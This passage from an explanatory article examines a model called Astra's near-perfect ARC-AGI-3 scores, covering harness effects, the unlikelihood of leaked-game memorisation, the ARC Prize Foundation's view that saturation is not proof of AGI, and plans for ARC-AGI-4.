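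Official tests also leave out the 55 fully private environments, although the technical paper defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on average across all the private games. Tufa Labs won the competition that uses those environments, scoring 72.56%, and Faisal reports that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Competition entries have to run offline, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models would do on the same games.

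Leaked games are an unlikely explanation for the scores near 100%. The Foundation has sent the semi-private games to many companies since March and relies on agreements not to retain the data. But a model that had memorised the solutions should have done well with either harness, and Astra's score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on its own notes. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because skills learned that way might still depend on good memory during play.

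The ARC Prize Foundation said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra saturated it. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests one narrow kind, in games that have fixed rules and a definite goal and always respond the same way to the same move. The Foundation accepts that Astra is a step change in what frontier models can do, but says the real world is more complex and open-ended than these games.

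This position is reasonable, and the Foundation took it before it knew the results. But if a high score shows only that a system can learn games of this kind under certain conditions, the low scores from the spring should be read just as narrowly, as evidence that those systems couldn't do so under the conditions of the test. With reasoning effort set to none, for example, Astra scored 35.2% with one harness and 96.7% with the other.

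According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.
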